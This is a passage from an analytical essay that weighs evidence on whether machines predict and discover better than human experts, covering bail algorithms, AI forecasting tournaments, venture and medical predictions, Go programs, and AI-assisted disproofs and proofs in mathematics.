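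*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of many studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions, which are made by a formula, were on average about 10 percent more accurate than those of experts. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, the formula had no substantial advantage, but a formula that only ties with an expert is still useful because it is much cheaper.

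A calculation shows how such a crude formula can win. Suppose a tutor predicts students' final marks from an entrance exam and their school grades, which are on the same scale and unrelated to each other. The best formula gives the exam twice as much weight as the grades, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the final marks, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. A formula that wrongly weights the two equally has a correlation of

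0.6 × (2 + 1) / √(2 × (2² + 1²)) = 0.57

Now suppose that the tutor gets the weights exactly right on average, but that her mood and other irrelevant influences add random scatter to her predictions. If the variance of this scatter is half that of the best formula's predictions, her correlation is

0.6 / √(1 + 0.5) = 0.49

The tutor knows more about which facts matter than is built into the crude formula, but she predicts worse because she applies her knowledge unevenly. This is probably also why, in the research Kahneman cited, an equation that imitated clinicians predicted better than the clinicians did. Since the formula in the example makes the systematic mistake, its success supports the idea that consistency improves judgement but is little evidence about whether freedom from bias does.

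The formula also depends on human knowledge. Someone has to choose which facts to include and say whether each one makes the outcome more or less likely.

### The bail study

Judges in the United States decide whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail, largely by predicting what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared judges with an algorithm that makes the same prediction.

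Researchers can see outcomes only for people whom judges released. If the algorithm would have released a man whom a judge jailed, nobody knows whether he would have committed a crime. Researchers can't safely assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because the judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the records.

Differences between judges offer a way round this problem. The judges in the study received cases more or less at random, so they saw similar mixes of defendants, but some released more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved. They count the ten that the algorithm rates as riskiest as jailed, then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the strict judge's 80. Both groups now have 20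 of every 100 defendants in jail, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could also reduce racial disparities at the same time. These results answer the objection that the judges only seemed to do badly because they cared about violence or racial fairness while the algorithm was predicting something else.

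These are best-case results from a simulation, and a real court might not achieve them. The algorithm also can't determine how many prevented crimes would justify jailing one more person, which is a value judgement. But the study is strong evidence that a machine can make the predictions behind an important decision better than experienced professionals do.

### Forecasting the news

Deciding bail is a narrow, repetitive task with a lot of data. Forecasting tournaments cover almost anything, from bond yields to civil wars, and many of their questions have no close precedent.

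The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score. If *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for one question is (*p* − *o*)². The forecaster's overall score is the average, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. If the true probability of an event is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

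The forecaster cannot control the second term. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so exaggeration worsens the expected score. For an event with a probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21. A forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5.

The strongest human benchmark comes from superforecasters. The name dates from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The organisers of one large team gave the title to the top 2 percent of its forecasters each year (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021, *Bias, Information, Noise*).

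ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from data series such as share prices, and market questions come from prediction platforms, where people forecast or bet on one-off events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

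A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. If they were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance about 41 percent of the time. The result gives no reason to reject equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and today's AI systems answer different questions. The institute compares the two groups by adjusting their scores for question difficulty, but it says this comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

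Superforecasters had raised this and other objections before the July result, in a survey reported in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objections still deserve a response. One is that many of the questions concern weather, sport and finance, where easy access to data helps AI systems. The July result on market questions weakens that objection considerably.

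Another possible explanation is that so many AI systems enter that one will beat the human score by luck. If 20 slightly inferior systems entered independently, each with a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. This is a good reason to distrust a single winner, but it doesn't explain well why 17 entries ranked above superforecasters on the dataset questions in July, when only one had done so until shortly before.

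The forecasting platform Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. When Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, it projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of leading AI systems against a team of professionals. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

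| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten human professionals still beat every AI system, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

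AI did better still in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times reported that AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the season that ended in September 2026, the first time an AI had won. The questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The Cup's entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, so FutureEval and ForecastBench are better evidence of how AI compares with the best. Together, the three competitions suggest that the best AI systems now forecast events a few months ahead about as well as the best people.

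### Ventures and diagnoses

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tests a kind of judgement that managers and investors make for a living. People and models predicted which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They made every prediction while the fundraising was still in progress, so none of them could know the answer.

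The models and the people worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the projects' names and the money raised so far. About twenty language models each judged every possible pair of projects twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons. The researchers divided the same comparisons among 346 managers, who made three each. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without the internet.

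| | Rank correlation with funds raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | more than 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | below 50% |

The last column shows how much money each forecaster's five favourites raised, as a percentage of what the five most successful projects raised. Random choice would average 18.9 percent. By this measure the managers were about as good as the better models, even though their ranking as a whole was barely better than chance. Projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and one raised more than a third of the total, so a forecaster who spotted the few big successes could score well on this measure despite misranking the rest. An investor might care about this column more than the others.

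The experiment is small. Gemini clearly beat the managers in rank correlation, but its lead over the best investor just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of about twenty models, so luck probably helped. Several versions of GPT-5 came close behind it, though, and many of the same models did well in a second test on 26 other projects. Claude models were among the strongest on most general tests at the time but ranked near the bottom of the models here, so a buyer who chose a model by its general reputation could have chosen badly.

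*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. The company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system made the right diagnosis 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

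The gap on the hard cases may partly reflect the choice of generalists, since a hospital would often send such patients to a specialist. The gap on the emergency cases is harder to explain this way. But real patients, unlike simulated ones, may forget a symptom or describe it badly, and the study didn't test how the system would do if it had to examine someone.

### Adding human judgement to a machine's

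Combining a person's judgement with a machine's does not always improve on the machine's alone. In a simple test by Csaszar and colleagues, averaging the rankings of Gemini and the best investor produced a ranking with a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's 0.74.

Why would a second opinion make things worse? Suppose that a machine's forecasts have a mean squared error of *A* and a person's have a mean squared error of *B*, that neither is biased, and that their errors are unrelated. The mean squared error of the simple average is

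(*A* + *B*) / 4

If a machine's estimates have a mean squared error of *A*, a person's have *B*, and their errors are uncorrelated and average zero, then averaging the two estimates gives an error of (*A* + *B*)/4. This is lower than *A* only if *B* is less than three times *A*. If the machine's error is 100 and the person's is 250, averaging reduces the error to 87.5. If the person's error is 400, averaging increases it to 125. The person's estimate is still useful in that case, because giving it a weight of 20 percent instead of 50 would reduce the error to 0.8² × 100 + 0.2² × 400, or 80. Averaging helps less when the two tend to make the same mistakes.

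So a human opinion may lower accuracy only because it is given too much weight. The right weight is hard to know beforehand. Csaszar and colleagues identified the best model after the results came in, and a company choosing beforehand might reasonably have preferred an average of several good models. An average of Gemini and GPT-5 Mini reached 0.77, although the improvement was not statistically significant.

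Most organisations combine human and machine judgement by letting a person overrule the machine, on the grounds that the person may have private information or catch the machine's mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining judges did at least as well as the algorithm, so a court might benefit from finding out whose overrides are accurate before giving every judge the same freedom.

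These results are evidence against the assumption that a human check at the end must improve a machine's prediction, but they don't rule out better forms of cooperation. A person can decide what to ask, supply facts that the machine lacks, or question its reasoning before it gives a final answer. Good Judgment argues for combining superforecasters with AI, and many human forecasters already use AI for research.

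### Less bias, less noise or more information?

If a machine predicts better than people, it may be less biased, less noisy or better informed. Satopää and colleagues built a statistical model called BIN (bias, information, noise) to separate these explanations. In their example, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice while forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. The Brier scores below follow from this example.

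| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| Also sees the first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Believes that heads has a probability of 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.200 |
| Sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first | 0 or 0.5 | 0.250 |

The forecaster who sees the first toss and the one who sees an unrelated toss both answer 0 half the time and 0.5 the other half. This variation improves the first forecaster's score because it follows the outcome, but worsens the second's because it is noise.

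For real events, the model assumes that an event happens when a hidden quantity *Z*\*, the sum of all the relevant signals, is greater than zero. The forecaster's own impression of that sum is *Z*. The three components are

bias = average of *Z* − average of *Z*\*

information = covariance of *Z* and *Z*\*

noise = variance of *Z* − covariance of *Z* and *Z*\*

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. The model needs forecasts of many events, because a single wrong forecast could result from bias, noise or missing information.

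Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the tournament that produced the superforecasters, using forecasts made 30 days before the answers were known. For ordinary forecasters, removing all the noise would have improved the Brier score by roughly 50 percent, removing the bias by about 25 percent, and complete information would have contributed the rest. Noise was also the largest factor in the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals. Less noise improved their score by 23.5 percent, less bias by 15 percent, and more information by 8.1 percent.

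One result in particular is hard to reconcile with the third premise. The organisers trained some forecasters to avoid biases such as overconfidence and ignoring base rates. The training improved their forecasts, but among people forecasting alone, less noise improved the Brier score by 6.2 percent, while less bias improved it by only 0.8 percent.

However, "bias" in the model means only a tendency to overestimate or underestimate the chance of change across all the questions. Overconfidence counts as noise. Anchoring could also look like noise if a forecaster started from a number too high on one question and too low on the next. Some of the noise may come from the cognitive biases that psychologists study, so the figures don't show that those biases cause only a quarter of the error.

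The study compared people with other people, so its percentages don't apply directly to machines, for which the evidence is less exact. When a formula outperforms an expert who has the same facts, its advantage can't come from extra information. Formulas that weight every fact equally also do well, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from consistency.

AI forecasters seem to owe much of their success to the amount of information they can gather. Telling the Future (2026), by a human forecaster who has worked with an AI forecasting company, says that AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but that it can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, the company's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian election board documents. With that much evidence, it can rely on historical frequencies where a person would have to guess. Telling the Future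 also says that AI systems are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability.

AI forecasters also reduce noise by combining several models' answers. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a study of human forecasts by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging can't make up for weak forecasters, though. In the summer FutureEval season, a team of the ten best AI systems almost tied with the professionals, while a team of all 274 systems scored −12.08.

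The venture tournament is harder to interpret. The managers and the models read the same summaries, but the models had also learned from far more text about products and customers than any manager could read. Noise probably explains only part of why the managers ranked the projects so poorly. Each project appeared in about 69 of their comparisons, so much of the scatter between individuals should have cancelled out.

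Csaszar and colleagues warn against describing the contest as biased humans against unbiased AI. They suggest that using a model replaces the varied errors of individuals with the model's systematic errors. For example, most of the GPT-5 versions ranked the projects very similarly. If one was wrong about a project, the others probably were too, so asking all of them would not have revealed the mistake.

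The third premise is therefore right that machines can predict better than people, but its explanation is doubtful. Much of the advantage comes from greater consistency and more information, and none of these studies shows that most of it comes from the absence of human biases.

### Conditional and long-range questions

Most of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within a few months and don't depend on anyone's decision. Decision-makers usually want to know what would happen if they acted differently, and they often care about results that are years away. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers forecasting, discussed how far AI's recent success carries over to such questions.

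A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts there told the blog that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters, and that they expected it to improve gradually. They were preparing a new test. Until its results are available, parity on ordinary questions is weak evidence of parity on conditional ones.

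Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who has to choose a policy. Suppose a city has good and bad years for burglary, equally often. It adds police patrols in 80 percent of bad years and 20 percent of good ones. Patrols always reduce the chance of a high burglary rate by 20 percentage points, from 80 to 60 percent in a bad year and from 30 to 10 percent in a good one. The chance of a high rate, given patrols, is

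0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

Without patrols it is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

Both forecasts are correct, but a mayor who compared them would conclude that patrols increase burglary, because the comparison mixes the effect of patrols with the reasons for adding them. To find the effect, the mayor needs to compare years that were alike except for the patrols.

An AI forecaster could help by estimating the chance of burglary under many combinations of circumstances, which would take people far too long. But its estimates are difficult to check, because the city either adds patrols in a given year or doesn't, and only one outcome can be observed. Kleinberg and colleagues faced the same problem with jailed defendants, and could get round it because judges received cases more or less at random. Few policy decisions allow such a comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute is using a strategy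 game, Freeciv, in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. This will show whether AI systems can tell causes from accompanying circumstances in a game, and may be a reasonable guide to whether they can do so elsewhere.

Long-range forecasts are hard to test because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that people still have an advantage over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters are too new for this to have been checked properly. Satopää and colleagues found that the mix of errors can change with the time left until the outcome, even within 60 days. Among trained forecasters, working in teams reduced bias more when the outcome was further away. A machine's freedom from some bias might therefore matter more in forecasts for the next decade than in forecasts for next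 month, although results from a 60-day period are weak evidence about ten-year forecasts.

Developers can shorten the wait for outcomes by giving a system only information from before some date and asking it about later events. They already do this over short periods to improve their systems. To test forecasts decades ahead, they would have to remove all knowledge of later events from the model itself, which is much harder than restricting what it can look up.

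Good forecasting methods can also fail on an unusual subject. Astral Codex Ten reports that both human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it solved one. A good forecaster should be wrong about one in twenty such predictions, so this miss alone means little. Repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying, though they may all stem from a single mistake about the speed of progress. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which may be a bad guide to a technology changing this quickly.

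## New ideas and the assumptions of experts

Forecasters choose between answers they are given, but researchers often have to think of the answer themselves. According to the third premise, a reasoner without people's systematic errors should be better at this too, because experts in a field share assumptions, and a wrong one can keep all of them from considering the right answer.

A researcher has to produce an idea, recognise that it is worth pursuing, and show that it works. A wrong assumption probably does the most harm at the second step, when a researcher drops an unorthodox idea without testing it. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* divides research more finely, into setting the agenda, formalising ideas, proposing conjectures, and solving and verifying results. A machine could be excellent at solving and verifying while contributing little to the other stages.

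### Go without human teachers

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, who said that its moves made him wonder whether the ones he knew were right. AlphaGo had begun by studying human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself, so it could not pick up habits from human players. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

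In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero, which was self-taught, with a network of the same design trained to imitate strong human players. The imitating network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day. It rediscovered many of the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, then came to prefer some variations that professionals had not known.

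Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined whether human play improved once such programs existed. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, KataGo, another superhuman program that learned by self-play, chose its own move in the same position and estimated each move's chance of winning. The quality of the human decision, with both rates in percent, is

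100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move)

If KataGo's move would win 55 percent of the time and the professional's 52 percent, the decision scores 97. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move that made a game different from every earlier game in the database, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that first differed at move 10 scores 50.

Decision quality changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Novelty also rose sharply, even though the growing record of past games makes it harder to play something new. Before superhuman AI arrived, the move that first departed from the record was 0.61 points worse than other moves, allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, these new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which still left the new moves about 0.09 points behind. Professionals seem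 to have become much better at choosing which new moves to try.

Human Go players could have improved by memorising the programs' moves, but Shin and colleagues give good evidence that memory is not the whole explanation. Move quality rose even among the roughly 60 percent of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, when nearly every game is unlike any before it.

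The study compares play before and after a date, with no group of professionals who went without AI, so it can't prove that AI caused the improvement, but a sudden rise after 66 nearly flat years makes coincidence unlikely. It is less clear how AI helped. Trying new moves may have improved people's play, or studying with the programs may have increased novelty and quality separately. The measure also depends on KataGo, so a player who copied one of KataGo's mistakes would score well.

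In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo by steering it into blunders. Human experts could learn the strategy and use it without a computer. A program that has never seen a human game can therefore have a serious weakness of its own.

Shin and colleagues suggest that AI can find better solutions because it is free of human biases, especially when it learns by self-play. Their results fit this suggestion, but AlphaGo Zero also played millions of games against itself, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime, so its success doesn't show how much of its strength came from lacking human habits and how much came from practice.

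### The unit distance problem

Nine dots on a sheet of paper can form eight pairs exactly an inch apart if they are arranged in a straight line, and 12 if they are arranged in a three-by-three grid, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* explains. In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how fast the largest possible number of such pairs grows as the number of dots, *n*, increases.

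Erdős found that a finer grid has more pairs of dots an inch apart. If neighbouring dots are a fifth of an inch apart, a dot is an inch from the dots five steps along its row or column. It is also an inch from any dot three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². A dot in the middle of the grid then has 12 dots an inch away instead of four. For a grid of 100 by 100 dots, the finer spacing increases the number of pairs from 19,800 to 56,248.

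Better choices of spacing give more partners, but the gain grows extremely slowly. Erdős's grids have about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant. As *n* increases, log log *n* grows without limit, so the exponent approaches 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that for any δ greater than zero, the number of pairs is less than *n*^(1 + δ) once *n* is large enough.

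Most experts agreed with him. Nobody had substantially improved on his grids in nearly 80 years, and mathematicians had shown that similar conjectures hold for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose reasoning model, which it was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems, had proved him wrong. For some fixed δ > 0, the model found arrangements of arbitrarily many dots with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs.

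The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The improvement is small in one sense, since multiplying the number of dots by 10⁵⁰ increases the guaranteed number of partners per dot only about fivefold. But the exponent does not shrink towards 1 as dots are added, as it does for Erdős's grids, so with enough dots the new arrangements beat the grids by any chosen factor.

Each dot in Erdős's grid corresponds to a Gaussian integer, a number *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with richer number systems, in which each number has many coordinates and each coordinate is a point in a plane. These systems contain many special numbers whose coordinates all have length 1. The model collected all the numbers whose coordinates fall within a fixed boundary, then kept one coordinate of each, which gives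 dots on an ordinary plane. Adding a special number to any number well inside the boundary gives another number in the collection, and the two corresponding dots are exactly one unit apart. As the number of coordinates increases, the number of special numbers grows fast enough to produce the extra power of *n*.

Number theorists already knew that suitable systems exist. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified proof only a few pages long, followed by separate comments from the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper. One of them, Thomas Bloom, argues that people missed the construction because finding it required a good mathematician who

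1. spent a lot of time on the problem,
2. seriously tried to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had often said it was true,
3. thought it worth a great deal of effort to extend Erdős's construction to other number systems, and
4. knew enough of the relevant number theory to see that existing results supplied the systems needed.

The combination of these four conditions can be very rare even if none of them is. If each held for one mathematician in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold for one in 10,000. If everyone stopped believing that Erdős was right, only the second obstacle would be removed, and all four conditions would hold for one in 1,000.

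Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. A related result reassured him. If no distance can occur much more than *n* times among *n* dots, then their roughly *n*²/2 pairs must have nearly *n* different distances. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had proved this consequence, and Gowers took their proof as a sign that the conjecture would eventually turn out to be true. But confirming a consequence is weak evidence for a conjecture when the consequence could easily be true even if the conjecture is false, as happened here.

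### Why the experts missed it

There is some evidence that the model succeeded because it was less attached to the accepted view. Arul Shankar, who read its recorded reasoning, reports in Alon and colleagues' paper that the model spent most of it looking for a counterexample. Daniel Litt suggests that human researchers may have anchored on the belief that Erdős was right. This use of "anchoring" is looser than in the wheel-of-fortune experiments, because Erdős's opinion was relevant evidence, even if people gave it too much weight.

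But Shankar also suggests that the model may be predisposed to attempt constructions. If so, it had an inductive bias that suited this problem but would waste time on a true conjecture. Models can also absorb the accepted view from human text, as they absorb other biases. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, and did better when they misled it into treating the problem as easier.

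Patience is another explanation, and the best evidence for it comes from Jacob Tsimerman. He tried to find a counterexample and even thought of the central idea, using number systems with more and more coordinates, but was put off by how many choices it involved and how often such approaches fail. Sawin explains in Alon and colleagues' paper that a mathematician would get no encouragement along the way, because replacing the Gaussian integers with any other single system, and then taking larger and larger grids, gives the same rate of growth that Erdős found. That result is no reason to expect a sequence of systems to do better. Tsimerman thinks AI may be able to explore such approaches for longer without becoming overwhelmed.

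The model could also draw on knowledge from both fields. The number theorists Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood had never heard of the problem before they saw the solution, so some people with the right tools weren't working on it.

Wood believes that if someone had assembled the nine mathematicians a month earlier and asked them to find a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. Nobody can test this, and Tsimerman warns that a proof always looks obvious afterwards. But Wood's claim is plausible, and if it is right, people needed a reason to look in the right place more than they needed a better mind. Mathematicians could get some of that benefit without a machine, and Wood told Scientific American that they should perhaps spend more time playing devil's advocate.

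Looking for a counterexample to a conjecture can make sense even if the conjecture is probably true. Suppose a mathematician thinks a conjecture is 90 percent likely to be true. If it is true, a year's work has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving it. If it is false, a year's work has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a counterexample. Her chance of success is 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.09 percent, if she looks for a proof, and 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent, if she looks for a counterexample. She should therefore look for a counterexample unless she values a proof more than about five and a half times as much. She might, because a proof of a famous conjecture often introduces powerful new methods. Mathematicians may therefore neglect counterexamples partly because of what they value, as well as because of misplaced confidence.

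Mathematicians usually work on a few questions that interest them, while AI companies run their models through long lists of problems and announce the successes. Quanta Magazine reports that in May a Google DeepMind system solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, or about 2.5 percent. That is impressive for a few hundred dollars per problem, but it means we can learn little from a single success about how often a model finds what experts have missed.

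Patience and breadth of knowledge probably mattered at least as much in this case as freedom from the experts' belief. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same problem many times. They would tell it in some runs that experts believe the conjecture, in others that experts doubt it, and in the rest nothing about what experts think. If the success rate barely changed, attachment to the accepted view would be a poor explanation.

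### Beyond counterexamples

Gowers at first thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had instead found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky. An objection to the third premise, suggested by his reaction, is that machines may be good at finding counterexamples but have no deep new ideas.

To make depth more precise, Gowers proposes in Alon and colleagues' paper to measure a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. "Look for a counterexample" is a one-bit hint, since it picks one of two options, although here it would have been unusually surprising. An expert without a *k*-bit hint can instead try all 2*ᵏ* possibilities. Gowers guessed that the unit distance counterexample needed only a short series of hints and Guth and Katz's proof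 a much longer one.

His measure helps to show when trying every possibility can replace insight. Ten missing bits leave 1,024 possibilities, which a machine can work through, but 150 missing bits leave more than 10⁴⁵. The search becomes manageable again if the machine can recognise progress. If the 150 bits are 30 five-bit hints, and the machine can tell whether each step is right before taking the next, it has to try at most 30 × 32 = 960 possibilities. A machine that finds a long and surprising proof therefore probably had some ability to tell which ideas were promising, and not just luck.

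The next famous result was another counterexample, this time to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns functions that move points using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one such function moves (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²), and another undoes it by moving (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* − *x*²). A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how a function stretches or flips the space around each point. The conjecture states that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another function of the same kind can always undo the first.

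In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. As reprinted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, it moves the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with coordinates

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

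The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (1, −1, 5), (−1, 2, 8) and (0, 2, −16) all to (0, 2, 0). It therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (0, 2, 0) back to three different points. Anyone can check the three points by hand, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the whole result by computer.

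SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* suggests that the hard part was searching an enormous range of possible functions. If so, the result fits Gowers's picture of a lucky or patient machine fairly well. People then supplied much of the understanding. Within four days, the mathematician Speyer had explained the example geometrically, in terms of the tangent lines of a curve. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, used that explanation to build further examples, with some help from Claude. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

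In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) described AI models as nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. Results over the following months made this hard to maintain. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. On November 20, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude.

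The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero. It implies that the number of primes up to any given number stays about as close as possible to a smooth formula. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis refutes the claim that machines find only counterexamples. It is harder to tell how deep its ideas are, because few people understand it yet. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that proving the hypothesis would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. It now looks likely that the proof makes such a connection. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 15-step explanation by Michael Rubinstein, which draws a surprising connection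 between the distribution of primes and elliptic curves and theta functions. A central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by a high power of some number but are too small for that to be easy. Mathematicians working with Claude cut the proof to 76,000 lines in five days, so much of its original length was unnecessary.

In Alpöge's account, which Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and Claude then pulled far ahead. He says Claude made tens of suggestions that amazed him, including one to link together a chain of transformations whose length increases with the square root of the range of numbers in question. If his account is accurate, Claude repeatedly saw which steps were promising, contrary to the objection.

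But the proof is little evidence that doubting experts helps, since nearly all of them already believed the hypothesis. Their assumptions about method may have been a greater obstacle. Many had expected a proof to require new theories, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, and it was not yet clear in November whether they were wrong. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, told the paper that OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis used many ideas that people had toyed with. He thought they might have lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them. Of these explanations, only a lack of courage or foresight seems at all like bias.

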